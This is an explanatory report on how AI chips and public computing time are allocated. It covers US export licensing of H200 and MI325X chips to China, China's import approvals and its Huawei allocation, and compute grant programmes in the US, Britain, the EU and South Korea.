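- The laboratory that tests each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal. It may test a sample that it picks itself.
- The chips must not go to military or military-intelligence users, or to nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, and none of these users may have remote access.
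- The buyer must describe its physical security and its know-your-customer checks.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, it must not pass on the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up a finished model) to users whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but compliance with the other conditions depends on what a company in China does after delivery. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate". At a hearing in February, a member of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether he trusted China to respect the limits on military use. Lutnick said he would leave that opinion to the president, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales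 at 75,000 per Chinese customer*.

BIS issued the rule without advance notice or public comment, as ECRA allows. It can replace it in the same way.

### What BIS approved

Outsiders can rarely see how BIS applies such a rule, because ECRA makes licence applications confidential. BIS does share them with the chairs of the relevant congressional committees, as it explains in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that a committee can then publish them if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

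On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released export license records for the H200 and MI325X. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history. The records run from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. They give the numbers of chips sought and approved for each buyer, according to HK01's *黃仁勳辭職｜中國企業申請進口344萬枚先進晶片 港科大申1.2萬枚*.

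| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Chips sought | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 658,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi | at least 99,780 | 99,780 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | 12,240 | none (undecided) |
| Li Auto | at least 8,260 | 8,260 |
| Great Wall Motor | at least 4,800 | 4,800 |
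| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All others | up to 1,515,130 | 345,028 |
| Total | 3,444,160 | 879,868 |

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. The approved chips would have nearly doubled that total. ByteDance and Tencent each received only 10,000 chips in August, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026).

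If BIS applied the 50% cap to everything it approved, American customers must already have received about 1.76 million chips of the two models.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, defended the process by saying that BIS had approved only about one chip in four and clearly wasn't approving everything, Inquisitr reports. That ratio makes BIS look stricter than it was, because it includes applications for which the January rule kept a presumption of denial. Nvidia had asked to send more than 1.1 million chips to units of ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). BIS returned all five of these applications. Excluding them, it approved about 38% of the chips.

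BIS looks even more generous when measured by the number of applications. Of 54 applications, it approved 21, returned nine, denied one and had yet to decide 23, so it approved 68% of the 31 it had completed. Shepardson reports that the government approved 69.9% of all applications involving China in the 2022 fiscal year. That figure covers every kind of controlled product, so the comparison is rough, but BIS doesn't seem to have been unusually strict about some of the most sensitive chips it licenses.

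Critics in both parties thought BIS had been careless. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS seemed to approve licences "with little scrutiny". Every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low", which supports his criticism because the rating could not have helped reviewers tell one buyer from another. Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, pointed out that Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspects are fronts for smuggling. He did not say whether BIS had approved sales to them.

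Chris McGuire, a former US official, complained that over 30% of the chips went to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. The figure is right for approvals, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,868 chips approved. But only Tencent, with 17% of the total, was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that the Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, soon withdrew that list, and added them again in June. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips, and BIS has its own definition of a military end user. Even so, it is odd for one department to name a company as a military concern while another approves its entire request.

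### The ceiling of 75,000 per customer

The January rule limits chip exports to China as a whole but does not set a limit for each company. In March 2026 officials were discussing a ceiling of 75,000 H200s per Chinese customer, with AMD's chips counting towards it, according to The Business Times. They had already set a limit of 1 million chips for the country. The customer ceiling would restrict how much computing power one company could concentrate. A million chips in one place could make one of the world's largest supercomputers, while 75,000 would fill a mid-sized data centre of about 100 megawatts.

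The records suggest that BIS did use the 75,000 figure, but more loosely than the officials had described. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each got 75,000 chips from Nvidia. ByteDance's subsidiary Beijing Zitiao Network Technology and Tencent's subsidiary Orient Power Holdings each got another 75,000 from AMD. If the ceiling had covered a whole corporate group and both suppliers, ByteDance and Tencent would have received half as much.

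BIS may have counted each subsidiary as a separate customer, or it may have applied the ceiling to each supplier separately. DiDi's approvals favour the second explanation, because Mathur lists 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips, together more than 75,000, for what appears to be the same DiDi company in Beijing.

If the ceiling applies to each supplier separately, a corporate group that can use both Nvidia and AMD gets 150,000 chips. Because AMD's MI325X is about a third faster than Nvidia's H200 in 8-bit arithmetic, those chips supply about 174,000 H100-equivalents, around a tenth of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025. If each subsidiary also counted as a separate customer, a group could get another allowance by setting up another company. Any per-customer ceiling therefore needs to treat companies under common ownership as one customer and add up their purchases from every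 supplier.

### Three designs for the rest of the world

The January rule deals with China. For other countries, American governments have tried or considered three quite different ways of dividing chips.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most systematic attempt to divide chip exports among countries. It sorted countries into three groups, commonly called tiers. The top tier, which included the United States and 18 allies such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, had no national caps. The bottom tier, which included China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial. Most countries were in the middle tier, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule allowed each of them to receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the cap was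 equivalent to 50,000 H100s, or about 0.25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The ceiling had large exceptions. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per company each year, about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards it. If it met security standards, a company from a middle-tier country could build up 5.06 billion TPP in a country by the end of 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. A certified company from the top tier could put up to 7% of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country and up to 25% in total outside the top tier, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. A certified American cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have placed 140,000 of them in India, nearly three times India's basic ceiling.

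Under this design, countries knew in advance how much computing power they could import, and companies had a reason to improve their security. The ceilings were set in total processing performance (TPP), so a country couldn't get more compute under the same ceiling by waiting for faster chips. But the rule treated friendly governments as second-class customers, and Nvidia and Microsoft argued that it would push those governments towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

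A draft rule that the press reported in March 2026 would have tied requirements to the size of the order, with no list of favoured countries. Buyers of up to 1,000 chips would have faced a fairly simple review. For orders of up to 100,000, the United States would have sought assurances from the buyer's government. If one company wanted more than 200,000 chips in one country, the host government would have had to make strict security promises and invest in American AI. The Commerce Department reportedly withdrew the draft later that month.

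Steps like these are flexible because a country can get more chips by accepting more conditions. They also give buyers a reason to split orders to stay below a threshold, which again raises the problem of defining a customer. The draft counted chips, reportedly GB300s, Nvidia's best at the time. Measured by 8-bit speed, 200,000 GB300s provide roughly ten times as much compute as the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for a whole country.

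The Gulf agreements do not use a general schedule. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to reach five gigawatts. Press reports described a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest for American companies operating there. The UAE promised to tighten its rules against diversion and to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

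The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, with security and reporting conditions. Saudi Arabia had just raised its pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. Each authorisation allowed the equivalent of more than 80,000 H100s, well above the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year ceiling for a country.

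### Licences as bargaining tools

The case for bargaining is that the United States controls chips that other governments badly want and can't easily buy elsewhere. In exchange for a licence, it can obtain security measures that it has no power to impose on a foreign state. It can also ask for investment in the United States, as it did in its deals with Gulf states. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for processing a licence application, so promises of investment are one of the few ways to include money in a deal.

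Foreign investment in American data centres may not protect the American lead. If the UAE finances one unit of compute in the United States for every unit it builds at home, the United States gets half of the new capacity. It already has more than 70% of the world's AI compute, so its share would fall if all growth took this form. Some of the money might have come to the United States anyway, and the new data centres there would need chips from the same limited supply.

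Timing is another difficulty. The United States loses most of its leverage once the chips arrive, while an investment pledge can run for ten years and shrink without any announcement. The United States can reduce this risk by licensing chips in stages, as the money arrives and the security measures are put in place. The authorisations of 35,000 chips look like a step towards this.

The argument over selling chips to China is mostly about dependence. Nvidia wants Chinese companies to stay reliant on American technology, so that Huawei lacks the revenue and developers to compete abroad. Opponents of the sales, inside and outside the administration, think the chips will help China build better AI and bring the United States nothing. The Business Times reports that Lutnick said plenty of people disagreed with Nvidia, but that "this is the president's deal". At the time, Trump hoped to settle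 H200 sales at a meeting with Xi Jinping.

Bargaining can undermine the security reason for export controls. If a government might grant a licence in return for a trade concession, the other government has good reason to treat a refusal as an opening position in a negotiation, and may doubt that the chips were ever dangerous. This seems a much bigger problem with China than with the Gulf states, because inspectors can visit a campus in Abu Dhabi that American companies operate, but have far less chance of checking who uses a server in Beijing.

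### Two bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to take part of this discretion away from the executive. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia lobbied hard against, would have required exporters to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final text that December.

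The January rule includes a weaker form of the idea, a condition that exports must not delay American orders. It is weaker because BIS wrote the condition and can remove it, whereas a statute would have bound BIS too, and because exporters certify their own compliance.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in individual chip sales. Mast introduced it on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced the H200 decision. It would require the government to notify Congress before selling an adversary any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, through a process like the one for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review a licence and possibly block it, according to Al Jazeera's *US House panel advances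 bill to give Congress authority*.

If Congress reviewed chip exports the way it reviews arms sales, it would probably rarely block one. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can't overrule the executive by a committee vote. Both chambers have to pass a resolution, which the president can veto, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The more likely effect is that members would learn about a sale to Tencent before it happened, instead of six months after its approval.

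The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, but the full House and Senate still had to pass it. If they have not done so by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, the bill will have to be reintroduced.

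## How China approves imported chips and shares out its own

A US licence allows Nvidia to sell chips to a Chinese company, but the chips still need China's permission to enter the mainland. For most of 2026 Beijing's permission has been harder to get than Washington's. The US government worries that Chinese companies will get too many American chips. The Chinese government wants its AI companies to have enough computing power but worries that they will buy so much from Nvidia that Chinese chipmakers lose customers.

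China doesn't appear to have published an import rule comparable to the one BIS issued in January 2026. Most of what outsiders know about its approval process comes from journalists' unnamed sources. The two agencies most involved are the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Neither responded to questions from Reuters, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

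### From a company's request to the border

A company that wants H200s has to explain why it needs them and why a Chinese chip would not meet that need. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek in July to expect limited approvals on this basis. Training a new model is probably the most persuasive reason. CNA, citing The Information, reports that officials offered the H200s for training and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

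The NDRC then decides on each purchase separately, whether a company orders directly from Nvidia or through an approved distributor such as Lenovo or Foxconn. In August, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners told Chinese customers that they could order H200 servers again, but every order still needed the NDRC's approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

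An approval can come with conditions on how many chips may enter the mainland and where the rest must go, and it can have little effect until the government settles those conditions. In January 2026 Reuters reported that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with conditions still under discussion. Hardly any of those chips had arrived six months later.

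Customs officers enforce these decisions at the border. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that China had stepped up inspections of Nvidia chips at major ports, and Reuters reported in January that customs officials had told import agents that H200s were not permitted. Officers can keep a chip out without knowing how its buyer plans to use it, but once it is in the country, they can't tell whether a company that requested it for training is using it for inference.

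### State-funded data centres and purchase ratios

China applies a stricter rule to data centres built with public money. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

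Local governments and state-owned companies help finance many Chinese data centres, so this rule could cover a large part of the market. But the rule doesn't seem to keep foreign chips out of every public institution. A university procurement result dated 21 October 2026 listed two H200 cards, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The Information had reported in January that university research was one of the special cases in which officials would approve the chip.

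The government has also used or considered ratios of Chinese to foreign chips. In 2024 Shanghai set a target for Chinese chips to make up more than half of those in its AI computing centres by 2025. The South China Morning Post reported in August 2025 that public data centres across the country faced the same requirement. In December 2025 Reuters reported that officials were discussing whether to make companies buy a certain number of Chinese chips with each H200. It is unclear whether they adopted the proposal or what the number would have been.

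Requiring a minimum share of a company's new chips to be Chinese limits imports most when Chinese chips are scarce and the company has the fewest alternatives. For example, if the required share is 60%, a company that can get 60,000 Huawei chips may import up to 40,000 H200s. If Huawei can deliver only 30,000, the company may import only 20,000.

The ratio's effect also depends on whether the government counts chips or computing power. If it counts chips, a company can meet the ratio with cheap, weak Chinese ones and do most of its work on the H200s. The company has to buy more Chinese chips if the government counts computing power, since each provides less than an H200.

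### The August deliveries and the Hong Kong condition

In the summer of 2026, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, the first significant deliveries to the mainland since Trump allowed the sales. Each company had to keep most of its US-approved quota outside the mainland, and regulators suggested Hong Kong. This condition was meant to support domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

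Hong Kong is part of China but lies outside the mainland's customs border. American export law has treated it as part of China since 2020, so a chip sent there needs the same kind of licence as one sent to Beijing. A company can therefore use up its American allowance without bringing any chips into the mainland.

In principle this needn't hurt a developer much, because an engineer in Shenzhen can train a model remotely on servers in Hong Kong. But the servers need electricity, and Hong Kong has little room for them.

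An H200 draws up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts because it also has processors, memory and fans. The Financial Times put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, which would fill 12,500 servers and need 125 megawatts. Hong Kong's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts in total, Tom's Hardware reports, so one company's allowance would use more than a fifth of the city's capacity, much of which is presumably already taken by other customers.

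| H200s placed in Hong Kong | Servers | Equipment load | Share of Hong Kong's 581 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 9,375 | 94 MW | 16% |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 125 MW | 22% |
| 600,000 | 75,000 | 750 MW | 129% |

The real allowance is probably closer to the 75,000 in the table, which matches the licence records, than to 100,000. Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* cites Reuters for the lower figure and the Financial Times for the higher one. Even at 75,000, the condition is hard to meet. If Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each brought 10,000 chips into the mainland and put their other 65,000 in Hong Kong, together they would need about 244 megawatts there, or 42% of the city's capacity.

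These figures also leave out cooling. Hong Kong's data centres use 1.62 units of electricity on average for every unit that reaches the computers, so 125 megawatts of equipment would draw about 200 from the grid. A new cluster of data centres in the city's Northern Metropolis should help, but it isn't due to open until 2029, when the H200 will be about five years old.

For most of the chips, permission to use them in Hong Kong therefore amounts to permission to store them there. This may suit Beijing, because the chips are close by and the NDRC could let more in if Chinese production was disappointing or a leading developer fell behind.

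### Requested, approved and delivered

Companies received far fewer chips than they requested. RTTNews (2026) puts the total sought from the United States at 3.4 million requests, but this must be the number of chips, because the licence records list only 54 applications.

| Stage | Chips | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sought from the US | 3,444,160 | Nvidia and AMD chips, December 2025 to May 2026 |
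| Approved by the US | 879,868 | The same chips, by 11 May 2026 |
| Approved by China in January | more than 400,000 | H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with conditions unsettled |
| Reported Chinese plan in July | possibly fewer than 200,000 | H200s for all companies |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 | H200s |
| Delivered to the mainland by August | about 20,000 | H200s for ByteDance and Tencent |

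The stages in the table cover different products and dates, so they don't track one group of chips exactly, but those differences are too small to explain the gap between approvals and deliveries. The August deliveries came to about 2% of what the United States had approved and about 5% of what China had approved in January for its three largest buyers. Tom's Hardware puts the second figure at 2.5%, but it counts only one of the two deliveries.

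By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to one of CNA's sources. If "several" means five, the mainland had received about 50,000 through approved channels, still under 6% of the American total.

### What $2.4 billion of sales could mean

Nvidia's sales figures seem at first too high for such small deliveries. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, but didn't say how many were H200s. At about $27,000 a chip, the price Reuters reported at the end of 2025, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 H200s. The 20,000 chips counted in August would account for about $540 million.

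Timing probably explains part of the difference, since the quarter ran for more than two months after the August reports. How Nvidia counts sales could explain much of the rest. In its filing for the previous quarter, Nvidia assigned revenue to countries based on where its direct customers had their headquarters, and warned that the chips might be shipped elsewhere. It also combined Hong Kong with China. If Nvidia counted licensed sales in a similar way, a chip that Tencent bought and left in a Hong Kong warehouse would count as a sale to China.

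The filing shows how far revenue can differ from deliveries. Nvidia reported $7.9 billion of revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong in the July quarter, but less than $890 million of that could have come from licensed data-centre chips. The other $7 billion presumably came from products such as gaming cards, and from equipment that those customers used or resold in other countries.

If the count of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is right, Nvidia probably still owns most of them, because its licensed sales, which include chips delivered to server makers, were far too small to cover that many. This fits a report from August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers.

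The sales seem to have exceeded Nvidia's forecast. In August Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that it made the same assumption for the next quarter. The second forecast alone would therefore be weak evidence that sales had ended, but Nvidia has also said that it stopped shipping.

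AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing. If so, Beijing never committed to taking many chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). While the halt lasts, the NDRC's decisions mainly concern the chips already in Hong Kong.

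### Who gets Huawei's chips

Chinese chips reach their users through a different set of decisions. Huawei designs its Ascend chips, and SMIC, a foundry whose largest shareholders are state-backed, makes them. SMIC can produce only a limited number of advanced wafers, the silicon discs cut into chips, and other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, also need these wafers.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese government had intervened in the distribution of SMIC's output because of shortages and was giving Huawei priority. No published quota shows how many wafers each chip designer receives.

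Giving priority to Huawei has some advantages. Developers would have to adapt their software to fewer kinds of chip, and Huawei has more experience than its Chinese rivals in linking thousands of chips together. But the policy also makes other developers depend on a competitor. Huawei competes with Alibaba and Tencent in cloud computing, so it has a commercial reason to keep chips for itself when they are scarce. Favoring Huawei also leaves less room for a smaller designer that might have made a better chip.

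Once SMIC has made the wafers, Huawei appears to make most of the remaining allocation decisions. It chooses how to divide its capacity between phone processors and AI chips, how many AI chips to keep for its own cloud, and which outside customers to serve first. The government influences these choices through buyers, for example by requiring state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. It could also tell Huawei whom to supply. There is good evidence that officials steer demand towards Chinese chips, but much less that they assign Huawei's Ascend AI chips to particular AI companies.

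Huawei would not necessarily finish more chips if the government gave it more of SMIC's wafers. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is probably the tighter constraint.

### What DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors

According to a transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, the company had received 16,000 Huawei chips, and Huawei would make about 750,000 in 2026. If both numbers are right, DeepSeek had received the equivalent of about 2% of Huawei's output for that year.

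Neither number is firmly confirmed, but press reporting supports the general account of a talk with investors. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who said Liang told investors he wanted to use more Chinese chips for training. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. This fits Huawei's public plans to release the Ascend 950DT, which is designed partly for training, that quarter. The article doesn't show that the chips have arrived.

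A third number, 200,000 chips, is even less certain. It could be an order that DeepSeek placed with Huawei or Liang's estimate of what the company would need. If DeepSeek ordered 200,000 and received 16,000, Huawei had filled 8% of the order. An estimate of need would not show how Huawei treats its customers. The similar but unrelated figure for H200s is the total that Beijing might approve for all Chinese companies.

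Huawei rates its recent models at between half and three-quarters of an H100's 8-bit speed, so its reported 2026 output of 750,000 chips would equal roughly 380,000 to 570,000 H100s. The H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100, so the 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong may have more peak computing power than everything Huawei makes in a year.

### What protection costs AI developers

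H200 prices in mainland China give some idea of how much developers lose. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip server, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, compared with Nvidia's reported price of about 180,000, though it includes the rest of the server. The university's purchase is a more reliable guide because it came from a tender. The university paid 437,350 yuan for each of its two cards, more than twice Nvidia's reported price.

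Companies have also looked for foreign chips that the rules treat less strictly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but comply with American export limits, according to an October Reuters report that CNA cites. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter. The cards may not all arrive, because in September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told companies to stop buying a similar Nvidia card.

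Liang describes the shortage as the main obstacle for Chinese AI. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports him saying that the gap with the United States comes mostly from resources rather than talent, and that DeepSeek has enough compute only for models of around ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). DeepSeek has released models with several hundred billion, so he was probably counting only the parameters a model uses at each step. He was speaking to investors, who might be more willing to fund a company whose main problem money could solve.

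The usual argument for protection is that a young industry needs customers before it can compete. Revenue from captive buyers pays for better chips, and developers who have to use Ascend chips write the software that makes them easier to use. If Chinese companies could buy every H200 they wanted, many would stay with Nvidia's software, and the United States could cut them off again.

But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping out an H200 doesn't create another sale for Huawei this year and only leaves a developer with fewer chips. The benefits of protection would then come later, by giving Huawei and SMIC the confidence to build more capacity and keeping developers from becoming more dependent on Nvidia. For Beijing, these benefits have to outweigh the loss of several hundred thousand H200s now. The chips in Hong Kong would have added around 60% to the compute that Chinese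 companies owned at the end of 2025.

Beijing's compromise is to admit some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and to reserve inference for Chinese chips. Feng cites analysts who see this as a way to ease the training bottleneck until domestic chipmakers catch up. The division is sensible in principle, but 10,000 chips per company is very little. OpenAI had about 170 times that much compute at the end of 2025.

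Chinese developers have nevertheless done well. Goel reports that K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, almost matched the best American models. Some developers also used smuggled chips or rented capacity abroad, so their success doesn't show that Chinese chips and approved imports were enough. The American rental rules of November 2026 could make it harder to rent capacity abroad, in which case the NDRC's restrictions would do more harm to developers that relied on renting.

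## How governments hand out publicly funded computing time

Many governments give researchers and small companies time on computers that the state owns, leases or subsidises, because an export licence doesn't help a university that can't afford the chips.

### The life of a grant

A government can get computing capacity by building a supercomputer, leasing chips from a cloud company or persuading companies to donate time. It then invites applicants to describe their project and state how many chip-hours they need (the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use). A team that wants 64 chips for 30 days needs 64 × 24 × 30, or about 46,000 chip-hours.

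Staff check that the project can run on the machine. For larger requests, experts usually compare the projects' merits as well. Successful applicants get a balance of hours and an end date, and scheduling software subtracts from the balance as they work. The software generally counts the chips that a job reserves, so a badly written program that leaves half its chips idle still uses up hours for all of them.

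Unspent hours normally lapse at a project's end date, but by then most of them are wasted, because computing time can't be stored. If a user gives back 10,000 hours in the last week of a project, the programme can use them only if somebody else has work ready to run. Programmes can reduce this waste by finding out early who won't use their grant. UKRI, the British research funding agency, expects applicants for its Innovator awards to have used a smaller award first. If they haven't, it treats the first month as a trial and holds back the full grant until they show that their plan works at scale.

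### Merit review in the United States and Britain

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported over 800 research projects, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it. It combines public supercomputers with computing time and tools from more than 25 private partners. NSF announced that one partner, the cloud company Voltage Park, had promised a million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. In 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will run it. The money pays for coordination and user support, not for a large new cluster.

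Researchers can apply for a start-up grant of up to three months, which reviewers decide on within two weeks, or a 12-month grant, which they consider monthly. These times come from Granted AI, a website for grant seekers. The site's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts the programme's total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS (quintillion operations per second), equal to about 3,800 H100s if those are 16-bit operations. The figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with a report by Sourwine, who writes for the Center for Digital Education, that a shortage of chips holds back both experienced users and newcomers.

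Britain's AI Research Resource runs on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to the government's page *AI Research Resource*. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips comparable to the H100. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to get time on it:

- Gateway: up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, for researchers in any British organisation
- Rapid Access: up to 20,000 chip-hours over three months, for small and medium-sized companies
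- AI Open Access: 50,000 to 1.4 million chip-hours over six or 12 months, for work in priority areas such as medicine, materials and nuclear fusion

The open call, which closed on 17 July 2026, offered about 8 million chip-hours, roughly a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. That is enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest, so the reviewers had to weigh the number of projects against their size. ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research* notes that winners get no money with their hours. This favours groups that can already pay their staff.

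Expert review is slow partly because reviewers are hard to find. For its Innovator awards, UKRI has tried making applicants review one another's proposals. This provides enough reviewers for the call, but it relies on applicants to assess their competitors fairly.

### Fast and slow tracks in the European Union

The EU's AI Factories are centres built around supercomputers that the EU and its member states buy together. They offer companies three access tracks, with more scrutiny for larger requests. *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from IT4I, the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives the terms.

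| Track | Chip-hours | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |

For the two smaller tracks, staff check only that the project is eligible and technically feasible, and serve applicants in the order they apply. A weak proposal can therefore get time before a strong one. But at $3 per chip-hour, 5,000 chip-hours are worth $15,000, and review by a panel of experts could easily cost a good part of that.

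The Large Scale track for companies has two cut-off dates a month, according to EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the supercomputers, so a company that just misses one should hear back in about a month. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lists six cut-off dates in 2026 for the scientists' track. Review takes about a month, so a scientist who just misses a cut-off could wait three months.

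### South Korea's contest

South Korea gives much more compute to far fewer users and can take it away every six months. In June 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest to build Korean models with about 95% of the performance of the world's best. The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and planned to eliminate one each round until two remained.

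Each team's first grant was either 512 Nvidia B200 chips or 1,024 H100s, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud supplied chips to the programme, so the ministry gave no chips to those companies' teams in 2025.

Each round has 100 points: 40 for benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), 35 for expert opinions and 25 for ratings from people who try the models. To meet the originality requirement, a team must also design its model and train it from scratch.

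On 15 January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams instead of one. NC AI appears to have lost on points, while Naver Cloud failed the originality test. According to Naver's own technical report, the parts of its model that process video and sound used the weights of an existing open model. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that these parts were a small share of the model. The ministry refused to consider this explanation because it came too late, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

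Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the call documents had explained the rule and that Naver had never asked about it. But he promised more detailed guidelines, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself. It seems harsh to eliminate a company under a pass-or-fail rule and then replace that rule with a graded one.

Ryu did not say where NC AI's chips would go, and Naver had no state chips to return. Both lost a place in the next round, which came with 768 B200s. The ministry offered one such place to any company that could form a team. In a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Ryu says the ministry might give more chips to the three remaining teams if nobody suitable came forward.

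The remaining teams began the next round immediately because the ministry was paying rent on their chips. The ministry later put the cost at 40 billion won ($30 million) for 1,000 B200s over six months. At that price, leaving the three teams' chips idle for a month while it looked for a fourth team would have wasted about 15 billion won.

Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao all declined to apply. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that many companies saw too little return for the risk (*Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). Losing a national contest twice is bad publicity, and a large company can rent chips elsewhere. Motif Technologies won the place, narrowly beating another startup, Trillion Labs. Motif started a month late, so the ministry let it finish a month late too, according to ZDNet Korea's *독자성 잣대 세분화…8월 2차 평가 '진검승부'* (2026).

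### The dispute over Motif

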